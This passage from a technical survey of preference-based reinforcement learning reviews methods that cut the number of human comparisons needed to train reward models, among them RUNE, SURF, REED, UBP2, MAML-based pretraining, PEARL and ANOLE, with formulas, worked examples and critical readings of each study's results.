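In an experiment on Quadruped, with 1,400 queries and ten runs, relabelling alone greatly improved performance compared with keeping the old rewards. Adding the exploration phase sped up learning and raised final performance further. Relabelling thus accounts for much of the gain, though the experiment covers only one robot and one query budget.

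*PEBBLE* also matched the true-reward agent on six Meta-World tasks, but using 2,500 to 50,000 queries. The researchers themselves taught simpler new behaviours, such as waving a leg, with 50 to 200. Most later methods keep *PEBBLE*'s loop and try to reduce the number of queries needed for manipulation tasks.

### Exploring where the reward is uncertain

*PEBBLE*'s exploration reward treats all unfamiliar states alike. A robot arm can find many new ways to wave in empty air, and they say nothing about how to open a drawer. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method called RUNE that sends the agent towards states whose reward is in doubt. After the first answers arrive, the agent trains on

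total reward = average prediction + β × ensemble disagreement

If three reward models give an action 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. With β at its starting value of 0.05, the bonus raises the total to 0.512. An action that all three models score at 0.5 gets no bonus, so its total stays at 0.5. Because the bonus is small, it mainly affects the choice between actions that look about equally good. It also shrinks during training, because β decreases slightly at every step. In the slowest setting, β falls to 37% of its starting value after 100,000 steps. New answers also change how much the models disagree, so the program relabels the bonus together with the reward.

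RUNE uses disagreement to change the agent's behaviour, rather than to pick a pair from existing behaviour as in active querying. Later queries can then include clips that the answers so far provide little information about.

Liang and colleagues added RUNE to *PEBBLE* on six Meta-World tasks, each with a full query budget and with half of it. The full budgets ranged from 1,000 queries for closing a door to 10,000 for opening a drawer. Averaged over the six tasks, *PEBBLE*'s final success rate was 90% with the full budget and 82% with half, and adding RUNE raised these to 97% and 95%. On every task, RUNE with half the queries did at least as well as *PEBBLE* with all of them. For opening a door, RUNE also learned reward models that were closer to the true reward.

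These differences are based on five runs per setting. On a sweeping task with 10,000 queries, RUNE scored 1 and *PEBBLE* scored 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give. The whole gap may therefore come from one unlucky run. The researchers also tried three fading rates for RUNE and reported the best, whereas plain *PEBBLE* has no such setting to tune. This evidence makes a twofold saving plausible but doesn't firmly establish it.

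### Learning from pairs nobody has judged

The replay buffer can supply any number of segment pairs without answers. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, use them by letting the reward model fill in some of the answers. The program draws a random unjudged pair and computes the probability that the teacher would prefer A. If that probability is above a threshold, it treats "A is better" as if the teacher had said so. This guessed answer is a pseudo-label. The loss becomes

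loss = loss on real answers + λ × loss on confident pseudo-labels

with λ set to 1 in the main experiments. The threshold is strict, at 0.99 or 0.999 depending on the task. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 0.99 requires the summed rewards of the two segments to differ by about 4.6, so the program discards all close calls. For small budgets it draws 100 unjudged pairs for every judged one.

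Training a model on pseudo-labels, which are its own guesses, can help even though they contain no new information about what the teacher wants. It pushes the model's predictions on unjudged behaviour further towards certainty, which helps if good and bad behaviour form fairly distinct groups and the real answers have placed a few examples in each. If the model is confidently wrong about a group, the same training makes it more confident. Two of the study's tests are consistent with this risk. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 made the walker learn worse, and using seven unjudged pairs per judged pair in each training batch, instead of four, also hurt slightly.

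*SURF* also gets more training examples from each real answer by cropping. During training, it takes a random stretch of 45 to 55 steps from each of the two 60-step segments and keeps the teacher's answer. The stretches can start at different points but must have equal length, because the formula compares summed rewards and a longer stretch would collect more. This assumes that small cuts at the ends wouldn't change the teacher's answer. That is nearly always true for a walking robot, but if a drawer comes open in the last five steps of a clip, removing those steps could well reverse the answer of a teacher who cares how the clip ends.

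On a walking task with 100 queries, pseudo-labels and cropping each improved *PEBBLE*, and together they did better than either alone. The advantage was largest with 50 or 100 queries. Cropping also beat two other ways of altering the clips. Adding random noise to the states made the results worse than leaving the clips unchanged.

In the study's best-known result, *SURF* learned to open a window with about 100% success from 400 queries, matching the agent trained on the true reward. With the same number of queries, *PEBBLE* succeeded only about half the time. This is a better measure of what *SURF* adds than Park and colleagues' observation that *PEBBLE* had needed 2,500 queries, about six times as many, for the same result. The 2,500 figure comes from the original *PEBBLE* experiments, which used 10-step segments on Meta-World, whereas *SURF* used 60-step segments. Counting both segments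 in each query, the teacher looked at almost the same amount of behaviour in each case, 50,000 steps for *PEBBLE* and 48,000 for *SURF*.

### Learning what actions lead to

Pseudo-labels use unjudged behaviour to train the reward directly. Unjudged behaviour can also train the features on which the reward depends, without guessed answers. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022) starts from the observation that an ordinary reward model scores each state and action separately, with no information about what happens next. People presumably judge by outcomes. If a robot opens a drawer several times with its fingers in slightly different positions, an answer about one pull should also apply to the others.

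Their method, REED, trains part of the reward model to predict the next state:

1. One network turns the current state into a short list of numbers, a second does the same for the action, and a third merges the two lists.
2. A simple layer predicts the next state's list from the merged one. The researchers keep this layer simple so that the merged list has to contain the information about what the action leads to.
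3. Another simple layer turns the merged list into a reward. Only this stage needs the teacher's answers, which also adjust the networks below it.

The program repeats the prediction training before each query session, on every transition in the replay buffer. The answers to 50 queries cover at most 5,000 steps, but the program can learn features from all the steps the agent has taken.

The prediction task has two versions: distillation, which trains the predicted list to point in the same direction as the real one, and a contrastive version, which picks the true next state out of a batch of other states. Distillation failed completely on both Meta-World tasks in the study, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole, with "collapses" reported for every budget. A common failure of this kind of training is that the network gives all states the same list, which makes prediction perfect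 but useless. The contrastive version worked on both tasks. It has some protection against this failure because it can't pick the right state if all states look alike.

On the walking task with 50 queries, *PEBBLE* alone reached 21% of the true-reward agent's return, averaged over training, while contrastive REED reached 62% and distillation REED 66%. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) say in a longer version of the study, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, that REED with 50 queries equals existing methods with 500. Their own figures only partly support this. *PEBBLE* with 500 queries reached 74% on the walking task and 86% on a running task, while REED with 50 reached at most 66% and 70%. In the 2022 results, contrastive REED passed *PEBBLE*'s 74% on the walking task with 100 queries, a fivefold saving. On the running task, REED was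 still well short of *PEBBLE*'s 86% with 100 queries. The 2022 figures support a tenfold saving on only one of the three locomotion tasks, quadruped.

To check whether extra training of any kind could have helped by making the features smoother, Metcalf and colleagues replaced the prediction task with one based on altered images. They concluded that the gains came from learning how the environment behaves.

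### Adjusting the reward by the behaviour it produces

In the methods above, answers shape the reward, and the reward shapes the value network. Meta-Reward-Net, which Runze Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022, also uses the value network to adjust the reward. According to *UBP2*, it does this through two nested learning loops. The inner loop trains the value network on the current reward, and the outer loop changes the reward according to how well the resulting value network performs.

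This addresses the problem that a reward model can fit 50 answers perfectly and still be a poor guide for training. But Metcalf and colleagues warn that the policy might bias the reward used to evaluate it, and they call for further study of whether this happens.

Their 2024 study tests REED against all three rivals with the same simulated teacher. Its figures for Quadruped need caution. At 500 queries, the entries for *SURF*, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net are identical, down to the spread between runs, to those that the 2022 version gave for three variants of Preference PPO. A copying error seems likely, and the comparison is more trustworthy without that robot. The remaining results, as a share of the true-reward agent's return averaged over training, are:

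| Task | Queries | *PEBBLE* | With RUNE | With Meta-Reward-Net | With *SURF* | With REED (contrastive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 50 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Walking | 500 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Running | 50 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Running | 500 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Button press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
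| Button press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Sweeping | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Sweeping | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Average | | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

RUNE, which had beaten PEBBLE in its own study, falls behind it here. This may be partly because the results here are averaged over the whole of training, which counts against an agent that gives up some return early on to explore, whereas Liang and colleagues reported the success rate at the end. In addition, REED's inventors ran this comparison, and new methods tend to do best when their inventors test them.

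The table shows more clearly where unlabelled data help. With 50 queries, *SURF* and REED raise the walking score from 0.21 to 0.47 and 0.62 respectively. With 500, the gains on the same task are much smaller, and on the running task *SURF* does considerably worse than plain *PEBBLE*. One would expect this if unlabelled data replace missing answers, since they would add less when answers are plentiful. On the manipulation tasks, no method exceeds half the true-reward agent's return with 2,500 queries.

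### Planning with a learned model of the environment

RUNE's agent earns a bonus for an uncertain situation only after reaching it. *UBP2* learns a model of the environment, so its agent can predict the results of its actions and look for such situations in advance. It uses no demonstrations, stored behaviour or pretrained reward model, on the view that starting from nothing is a more realistic test.

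The program trains ensembles of three kinds of network. One predicts the next state, one predicts the reward and one estimates long-term value. Before each action it imagines 512 possible sequences of actions, 7 or 11 steps long depending on the task. It keeps the best 64, generates new sequences resembling them, and repeats this six times. The robot then carries out only the first action of the resulting plan, and the planning starts again from wherever that action leads. In slightly simplified form, the score of an imagined sequence is

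score = Σ γᵗ (r + λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂) + γᴴ (q + λ₃u₃)

where the sum runs over the H imagined steps, r is the predicted reward and q the estimated value of what comes after the last step. The discount γ makes later steps count for less. The u terms measure how uncertain the ensembles are about the reward, the next state and the long-term value, and the program tunes the λ weights as it goes. Suppose one plan has a predicted return of 5 and a total uncertainty of 0.5, and another has 4.8 and 1. With all weights at 1 the totals are 5.5 and 5.8, so the robot tries the second plan and finds out more. Once the query budget runs out, the program stops planning and uses an ordinary learned policy.

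The experiments used a simulated teacher and ten Meta-World tasks, with 10-step segments and a million steps of practice. The scores below are success rates averaged over all of training, so an agent that learns early scores higher than one that reaches the same level late. "Planning only" is the same system without the uncertainty terms and with a simpler way of choosing queries.

| Task | Query budget | *UBP2* | Planning only | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net |
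|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close door | 500 | 97.8 | 95.6 | 91.5 | 94.2 |
| Close window | 500 | 93.1 | 74.7 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| Press handle | 1,000 | 93.4 | 90.8 | 84.5 | 81.5 |
| Press coffee button | 1,000 | 86.2 | 75.3 | 90.4 | 87.7 |
| Open faucet | 2,000 | 89.5 | 83.6 | 83.1 | 80.1 |
| Open door | 2,000 | 70.7 | 61.5 | 41.7 | 48.2 |
| Unlock door | 2,500 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 56.1 | 65.6 |
| Sweep into hole | 5,000 | 36.4 | 1.1 | 35.5 | 28.3 |
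| Open drawer | 5,000 | 77.7 | 43.7 | 35.9 | 38.1 |
| Hammer nail | 10,000 | 29.9 | 14.8 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| Average | | 76.1 | 62.6 | 60.8 | 61.6 |

Planning by itself barely improved on the older methods, so most of the gain came from the uncertainty bonuses and the choice of which pairs to compare. The full method averaged 76.1. Removing the bonus for uncertain rewards, which is RUNE's idea, lowered the average only to 75.5. Removing instead the bonus for uncertain next states, which encourages the agent to learn how the environment works, lowered it to 69.8, and keeping both bonuses but choosing pairs by a simpler method lowered it to 69.3.

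That way of picking pairs is hard to reconcile with the theory of informative questions. The program adds the average predicted probability that A wins to the reward models' disagreement about it, and asks about the pairs with the highest total. Three reward models that put the probability at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give a total of 0.83. Three that all put it at 0.99 give 0.99, so the program picks the pair whose answer it can already predict. The researchers intended the rule to favour valuable behaviour as well as uncertainty, and it beat selection by disagreement or by answer entropy on the difficult tasks they tried. It is unclear why the rule works, because a high probability that A wins means only that A is predicted to be better than B, and both could be bad.

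The study's mathematical guarantee doesn't show how many queries are needed either, because it is stated in terms of episodes of practice. It limits regret, the return that the agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. Under the study's assumptions, total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Those assumptions include Gaussian-process models whose uncertainty is accurate, whereas the working system uses ensembles of neural networks. The researchers acknowledge both gaps.

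The budgets in the table were common in earlier studies, so the main result is that the agent learns sooner from a given number of answers. The researchers also report that the method stayed effective with reduced budgets in a smaller test on two tasks. The advantage depends on how well the agent can predict the environment. When the agent worked from camera images, *UBP2* did no better than planning alone on a walking task, and older methods without a learned model of the environment beat both on a running task.

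## Training the reward model on earlier tasks first

The methods that build on *PEBBLE* start every task with an untrained reward model, so the first few hundred answers have to teach it even what is true of almost every manipulation task, such as that the hand should approach the object. Hejna and Sadigh train the reward model on other tasks first, so that answers about the new task only have to teach it what is specific to that task.

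They presented training on earlier tasks as an alternative to choosing better questions. Most active querying methods assume linear rewards, which they consider too simple for realistic robot tasks. They also cite studies from other areas of machine learning in which active selection saved little data compared with random sampling. Data from other tasks can make up for having fewer human answers if the tasks have something in common. For example, opening a window and opening a door both involve reaching for a handle and moving it.

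Hejna and Sadigh adapt the reward model to the new task and train the policy by reinforcement learning. Other researchers had adapted policies directly, but fitting a reward model to human comparisons is an easier learning problem than reinforcement learning, so it should require fewer comparisons. Their approach requires states and actions to be described in the same way across all tasks, but the rewards and the way objects respond to the robot can differ.

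Training on the earlier tasks doesn't require human answers. If the stored data include rewards, a simulated teacher can use them to label any pair of segments. If only the trained policies are left, the program can assume, for example, that the window-opening policy opens windows better than the other policies do. The experiments used stored rewards, which gave about 1.5 million labelled pairs.

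### Weights that are easy to adapt

The simplest way to use these pairs is joint training, which fits one reward model to all the earlier tasks and then continues training it on answers about the new one. But the earlier tasks may conflict. A segment that is good for opening a window is bad for closing it, so the model learns a compromise, and joint training does nothing to make that compromise easy to change.

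*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) proposed training a model directly to be easy to adapt. Its method, MAML, is a form of meta-learning, which means training on many tasks so that the model can learn a new one from little data. MAML works with any model that learns by gradient descent. The gradient, written ∇, measures how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases, and gradient descent moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

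Let ψ be the reward model's weights and L the preference loss from the training loop. For each earlier task i, the program draws one set of comparisons, Dᵢ, to learn from and another, Dᵢ′, to test on. MAML then alternates between two updates:

inner update: ψᵢ = ψ − α ∇L(ψ, Dᵢ)

outer update: ψ ← ψ − β ∇ Σ L(ψᵢ, Dᵢ′)

The inner update makes a temporary copy of the weights and adapts it to one task. The outer update changes the original weights so that the adapted copies would have done better on the test comparisons. The program then discards the copies and repeats the process with other tasks. Hejna and Sadigh used four tasks at a time, with 32 comparisons for learning and 32 for testing, and also learned the inner step size α during training.

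A reward model with a single weight w shows what an inner update does. Suppose the reward is w times a feature, such as how far a drawer is open, and that segment A has 2 more of this feature than segment B when summed over all steps. The Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2w))

When w is 0, the prediction is 0.50. If the person chooses A, the gradient of the loss is −2 × (1 − 0.50) = −1. A step of size 1 moves w from 0 to 1, and the prediction rises to 0.88. If the person chooses B, w moves to −1 and the prediction falls to 0.12. One answer is enough to make the model favour either opening the drawer or closing it.

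A worse starting point would be w = 2, where the model already gives A a 98% chance. If the task is to close the drawer and the person chooses B, the same step lowers w only to 0.04, so the model still gives A a slightly higher chance than B.

Joint training on equal numbers of opening and closing comparisons would also arrive at w = 0, so this example doesn't distinguish it from MAML, but one with a second weight does. Let the reward be u × v × the feature. When v is 0, the prediction is 0.50 whatever u is, so changing u doesn't change the joint training loss. But u determines how much an answer changes the model. After one answer in favour of A, the prediction rises to 0.62 if u was 0.5, 0.88 if u was 1, and 0.99 if u was 1.5. MAML's outer update reduces the loss measured after this step, so it raises u.

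In a large network, u corresponds roughly to the features that the lower layers compute, and v to how the top layer combines them. Finn and colleagues similarly describe MAML as building an internal representation that suits many tasks, so that slight changes to the top layer may be enough for a new task.

The outer update takes a lot of computation because it requires calculating how a change in the starting weights would alter the result of the inner step, which means taking the gradient of a gradient. Finn and colleagues also tried a first-order version, which leaves out that part of the calculation.

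### Adapting to a new task

Once pretraining is over, Hejna and Sadigh use a loop much like *PEBBLE*'s:

1. The agent starts practising with an ensemble of three pretrained reward models.
2. Every 5,000 steps on Meta-World, the teacher answers between 8 and 20 queries. The program chooses the first session's queries at random and later ones by ensemble disagreement.
3. The program resets all three reward models to their pretrained weights.
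4. It adapts them to all the answers collected so far, using at most 40 gradient steps and stopping once they predict 95% of the answers correctly. If they fall short, it continues with Adam, a standard training algorithm.
5. Soft actor-critic trains the policy on batches from the replay buffer. The program computes the rewards for each batch as it draws it, using the newest reward models.

Step 5 has the same effect as relabelling. The loop leaves out *PEBBLE*'s initial exploration phase, which Hejna and Sadigh found made little difference on manipulation tasks.

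Step 3 resets the reward models to their pretrained weights because MAML has prepared only those weights for quick adaptation. Weights already updated over several sessions may not adapt as quickly. They may also fit the earliest answers too closely, since those have been in the data longest and concern clips of a clumsy agent. The reset discards what the reward models have learned about the new task, but the answers are still stored, so the program can fit old and new ones together.

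To test this, Hejna and Sadigh ran a version called Init, which loads the pretrained weights once and then trains continuously, as *PEBBLE* does. Init generally did better than *PEBBLE* but worse than the full method. It also uses Adam throughout instead of MAML's learned step sizes, so the gap between Init and the full method reflects the whole adaptation procedure, not just the reset.

### Results in simulation

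In their main experiment, Hejna and Sadigh used ten Meta-World tasks for pretraining and six others for testing. A simulated teacher answered the queries, and each method had five runs per task. In the full-budget comparison, the few-shot method received one-twentieth as many queries as *PEBBLE*. The times below assume four seconds per answer.

| New task | Few-shot queries | Time for a person | *PEBBLE*'s full budget | Few-shot method matched the true-reward agent |
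|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 200 | 13 minutes | 4,000 | Yes |
| Close door | 200 | 13 minutes | 4,000 | Yes |
| Unlock door | 500 | 33 minutes | 10,000 | Yes |
| Press button | 500 | 33 minutes | 10,000 | No |
| Open drawer | 1,000 | 1.1 hours | 20,000 | Yes |
| Sweep into hole | 2,500 | 2.8 hours | 50,000 | Yes |

The few-shot method reached a success rate near 100% on almost all the tasks. It fell short on pressing a button, and Hejna and Sadigh don't explain why. With the same small query budgets, *PEBBLE* didn't learn a useful policy. On three tasks (closing a window, unlocking a door and sweeping), the few-shot method did nearly as well with half as many queries, which would be 100, 250 and 1,250 respectively.

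Hejna and Sadigh chose both of the budgets behind the twentyfold saving. They didn't look for the smallest budget with which *PEBBLE* would succeed, so the true saving could be smaller. Results in *UBP2* suggest that it is, at least on the easiest tasks. In that paper, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net learned to close doors and windows with 500 queries and no data from other tasks. Those queries used 10-step segments, whereas Hejna and Sadigh used 25-step segments, so the 500 queries contained the same amount of behaviour as Hejna and Sadigh's 200, which was 10,000 steps.

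The benefit looks larger on harder tasks. In *UBP2*, the same two methods averaged less than 40% success at opening a drawer, even with 5,000 queries. With only 1,000 queries, each showing half as much behaviour, the few-shot method matched an agent trained on the true reward. The comparison is rough because the *UBP2* figures are averages over all of training.

Hejna and Sadigh also tested a task in which a simulated cheetah had to run at 1.5 metres per second. Pretraining covered ten other speeds, from 0.25 to 2.75 metres per second. The few-shot method stopped improving after about 100 queries, however they were spread over training, while *PEBBLE* performed far worse even with 1,000 queries.

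The setup favored the few-shot method in two ways. The target speed lay between speeds it had already trained on, and only one number in the reward formula changed from speed to speed. *PEBBLE* also ran without its exploration phase, which its inventors had shown to help with locomotion. Init did about as well as the full method, though its final performance was slightly worse under two of the three query schedules. That makes sense if the new task is so close to the old ones that almost any use of the pretrained weights will work.

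A person can also specify a new task with little effort by giving examples of states that count as success. Hejna and Sadigh compared their method, using 200 queries, with one that learns from 200 such examples. On the running task, the example-based agent learned more slowly and reached a lower level of performance, even with examples from an expert policy. It failed completely when the examples were random states with the speed changed to the correct value, because a running animal's joint positions have to fit its speed. It also failed to get a moving point around a barrier to a distant goal, whereas the few-shot method nearly matched an agent trained on the true reward. A person making comparisons can favour clips that show partial progress, which is information that examples of success leave out.

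### On a real robot arm

The last test used a Franka Panda, a robot arm common in research laboratories. In one task the arm had to move its hand to an unknown target position, and in the other it had to push a block to an unknown target position. The reward models were pretrained on 75 targets for reaching and 16 for pushing. For each new target, the agent then learned in simulation, with 200 queries for reaching and 2,000 for pushing. Only the finished policies ran on the real arm, so the test shows how well they transferred from simulation, but not how well an agent could learn from queries on the arm itself.

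| Task | Few-shot error (metres) | *PEBBLE* error (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach, first position | 0.061 ± 0.041 | 0.105 ± 0.056 |
| Reach, second position | 0.056 ± 0.009 | 0.129 ± 0.067 |
| Push, first position | 0.188 ± 0.175 | 0.280 ± 0.065 |
| Push, second position | 0.056 ± 0.035 | 0.173 ± 0.097 |

The few-shot method had the smaller average error every time, but none of its averages met the researchers' threshold for success of 2.5 centimetres for reaching and 5 for pushing. At the first pushing position, the block ended up almost 19 centimetres from its target on average, nearly four times the block's width. The second position was easier for both methods, probably because the cameras tracked the block better on that side of the table. The pushing results come from only two training runs for each position, so it is uncertain how much worse *PEBBLE* is.

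### Transferring labels without new queries

MAML trains the reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks, but the model still needs human comparisons from the new task. *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the earlier comparisons to predict the labels for the new task. It starts with four source segments, two from a competent policy and two from a random one, with a label for each of the six possible pairs. It also uses unlabelled behaviour from the new task.

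A program can't compare the two tasks' segments directly, because a position that is good for pressing a button means nothing for opening a window. It can, however, measure how far apart the segments are within each task. The program looks for the matching T between source and target segments that minimizes

mismatch = Σ (d(i, i′) − d(j, j′))² × T(i, j) × T(i′, j′)

where i and i′ are source segments, j and j′ are target segments, d is the distance between two segments of the same task, and T(i, j) is the strength of the match between i and j. This is an optimal transport problem, which asks how to move one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. The version that compares distances within each set is the Gromov-Wasserstein distance.

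Suppose the two competent source segments are 1 unit apart, the two random ones are 3 apart, and each competent segment is 10 from each random one. In the new task, the program finds one pair of segments 1 apart and another pair 3 apart, with each segment 10 from both segments in the other pair. Matching the close pair with the competent segments and the other pair with the random ones gives a mismatch of zero, so the program labels both segments in the close pair as better than both in the other pair. In general, it weights each source label by the strength of the match and rounds the result to a plain preference.

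This method can fail because distances alone don't determine which behaviour is good. In the example, if both pairs in the new task were 2 apart, the two ways of matching them would fit equally well, and the program could just as easily rank failure above success. The method works only if competent behaviour produces similar patterns of distances in both tasks, for example if competent segments resemble each other more than random ones do.

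On average, 74.9% of the transferred labels were correct. To reduce the effect of the incorrect ones, Liu and colleagues train a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each reward. A large variance marks a reward as uncertain, so a wrong label has less effect on the mean. An extra term in the loss keeps the variances from shrinking to zero.

The policy then learns only from the stored behaviour. In the table, the source task is pressing a button for the first four tasks and fitting a square nut onto a rod for the last two. The last column shows results for an ordinary reward model with correct labels.

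| New task | Transferred labels correct (%) | Success with transferred labels (%) | Success with correct labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open window | 87.0 | 88.0 | 89.2 |
| Close door | 78.0 | 78.4 | 94.8 |
| Open drawer | 76.6 | 84.0 | 96.6 |
| Sweep into hole | 69.5 | 80.0 | 86.0 |
| Move can | 70.0 | 34.8 | 35.6 |
| Lift cube | 63.2 | 74.4 | 68.8 |

Across all ten combinations of source and target tasks, the success rate was 78.1% with transferred labels and 83.8% with correct labels. Results varied a good deal between runs. When the source task was button pressing and the target was closing a door, the standard deviation was almost 30 percentage points.

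Agents that learn from stored behaviour can do well even with a poor reward, as *OPRIDE*'s tests with zero reward showed, so high success doesn't prove that the labels were useful. On the Meta-World tasks, the full method averaged 84.0% success, while a simpler method that copied labels according to the direct similarity between segments averaged 38.1%, which is good evidence that the labels helped. This comparison wasn't possible on the can and cube tasks, because the simpler method couldn't handle their different state descriptions. On the cube task, the agent did better with labels that were wrong more than a third of the time than with correct ones. Either the more robust reward model made up for the errors, or the labels mattered little.

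The Meta-World results are also not entirely label-free, because Liu and colleagues collected the stored behaviour by training *PEBBLE* on each new task. That training used 2,000 correct labels for opening the window or closing the door, 4,000 for the drawer and 8,000 for sweeping. The transfer method didn't use those labels, but it did use segments from an agent that had learned from them. Someone facing a truly new task wouldn't have such segments.

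Transferred labels may be more useful as a supplement to a few correct ones. In another test on three tasks, Liu and colleagues combined 0 to 20 correct labels with enough transferred ones to make 100. The mixture did better than the correct labels alone, and its advantage was greatest when there were fewest correct labels. On the window-opening task, 5 correct labels and 95 transferred ones gave better results than 100 correct labels did with the ordinary reward model.

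A newer method learns to recognize what a person might want instead of guessing it from distances. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) study named styles instead of pairwise comparisons. For example, a robot may grasp a cup high or low, and either is correct if the user asks for it. Their model learns from labelled demonstrations of earlier tasks to carry out a requested style and to recognize the style of a demonstration. For a new task with unlabelled demonstrations, a frozen copy of the recognizer guesses the labels, and the policy trains on the demonstrations and these labels.

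In simulation, the researchers tested five pairs of styles, using eight earlier tasks and 100 demonstrations of a new task for each pair. The recognizer labelled 96.4% of the new demonstrations correctly. The robot then followed the requested style 83.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a policy trained on the new demonstrations without labels. Both methods completed the task about equally often. On a real arm, style preferences carried over from moving objects to pushing bowls and from air hockey to billiards. The robot followed the requested style in 37 of 40 trials, compared with 21 for the policy trained without labels.

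A policy can lose what it learned from earlier tasks if training on the new data doesn't require it. For two of the simulated styles, grasp height and placement, the policy already followed the request 88% and 80% of the time before any training on the new task, though it often failed at the task itself. Training on unlabelled demonstrations reduced these figures to 50% and 52%, no better than chance. With guessed labels, they were 90% and 83%.

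The method reduces the labels needed but not the demonstrations, since every new task still needs demonstrations that include both styles. It also can't recognize a style that had no labelled examples in its training. Ten correctly labelled demonstrations, without the other 90, were enough for 86% on grasp height and 75% on placement, so the recognizer adds fairly little on these two styles when a person can label ten demonstrations in a few minutes.

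### Treating languages as tasks

Researchers have also applied MAML to the reward models behind chat assistants. Developers often have large sets of comparisons for a few widely spoken languages and almost none for many others. In *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) treat each language as a task. Each comparison consists of a prompt and two responses, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses the reward of each whole response instead of a sum of rewards over steps.

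The reward model goes through the same two updates, with 16,000 comparisons for each of four Romance languages. It then adapts to a new language with 100 comparisons, and a language model trains on the adapted reward. In the smaller of two set-ups, the reward model has 1.7 billion weights and the language model has 270 million, which is very small by current standards.

Lin and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. One used only the 100 comparisons. The other trained jointly on the same Romance data, with the inner step size set to zero, which isolates what MAML adds. The score is the percentage of 1,000 prompts on which a separate reward model scored the trained model's response higher than the original, untrained model's, so 50% means no improvement.

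| New language | 100 comparisons only | Joint training first | MAML first |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 49.1 | 64.6 | 66.2 |
| Catalan | 50.0 | 63.0 | 63.3 |
| Romanian | 60.3 | 63.4 | 85.2 |
| Arabic | 50.7 | 59.3 | 76.9 |
| Slovak | 76.2 | 75.6 | 77.3 |
| Indonesian | 48.7 | 44.2 | 82.1 |

The study's headline gain of 33.4 percentage points is for Indonesian and compares MAML with training on the 100 comparisons alone. In French and Catalan, nearly all the gain came from having data in related languages, since joint training did almost as well as MAML. MAML made a large difference in Romanian, Arabic and Indonesian. Joint training on Romance languages left the Indonesian model slightly worse than no pretraining, the kind of compromise an inner update is meant to prevent.

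In Slovak, all three methods scored about the same, although MAML's reward model predicted held-out preferences better than the one trained on 100 comparisons, so a better reward model didn't produce a clearly better language model. Lin and colleagues also used MAML in an earlier stage, when the language model learns to imitate good responses. In the other rows, some of the improvement over the 100 comparisons alone may therefore come from that stage and not from the reward model.

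Another weakness is that the judge is itself a reward model with the same architecture as those it helps to assess, so it may make the same errors. Even a winning response can be poor at this scale. For example, one of the study's sample responses, in Romanian and from a related method that trains the language model directly on comparisons, was more relevant than its rivals but still repetitive and ungrammatical.

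Like pretraining on unlabelled behaviour, pretraining on earlier tasks helps less when comparisons are plentiful. With 12,000 French comparisons, MAML scored 72.1% and the model without pretraining 69.3%, a much smaller gap than with 100. Joint training scored higher than both, at 73.5%, and still beat MAML with 40,000 comparisons. In Catalan and Romanian, MAML remained the best of the three with either number of comparisons.

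The extra computing is modest because Lin and colleagues use the first-order version of MAML. For a reward model with 7.1 billion weights, pretraining took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 8 for joint training. Adapting the model to 100 comparisons took 15 minutes. Lin and colleagues also prove, for linear reward models, that the first-order method gets within a fixed distance of the best starting weights, and that this distance grows with the inner step size and the differences between languages. The proof doesn't establish how many comparisons a new language needs.

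The same procedure can treat each person, instead of each language, as a task. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses some of each user's feedback for the inner update and the rest to test the adapted reward model, so that the starting weights suit people who have given only a few answers.

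## Describing the new task or person by a few numbers

MAML prepares a reward model to change quickly, but learning a new task can still change any weight in the network. Some tasks require much less change. Hejna and Sadigh's running tasks, for example, differed only in target speed, so a program designed around this fact would have just one number to find. Usually the differences between tasks aren't specified in advance, but a program can learn a latent task variable, a short list of numbers that captures how earlier tasks differed. It then learns a new task by finding the right values for those numbers, which may take only a handful of comparisons.

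### Choosing from a pool of candidate tasks

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, adapt simulated robots to new tasks with ten queries. Their method, ANOLE, describes each task by five numbers, written z. It first trains three components on earlier tasks, using the true rewards:

- Each earlier task gets its own values of z. The program learns an average and a spread for each of the five numbers, so a task occupies a small region instead of a single point.
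- The policy receives z as an extra input, so changing z changes what the robot tries to do. Soft actor-critic trains this policy on all the earlier tasks.
- A preference predictor receives z and two segments. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to scores that depend on z, which gives the probability that a person would prefer segment A if z described the task.

For a new task, the program draws a pool of candidate values of z from the regions of the earlier tasks. The person compares ten pairs of segments from stored experience, and the program counts how many answers each candidate predicts wrongly. It then runs the policy with the candidate that has the fewest wrong predictions.

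Suppose a robot has to learn which direction to walk, and the person wants it to go north. The person prefers a clip of the robot heading north-east to one of it heading south-east. This answer counts against every candidate that represents a southerly direction.

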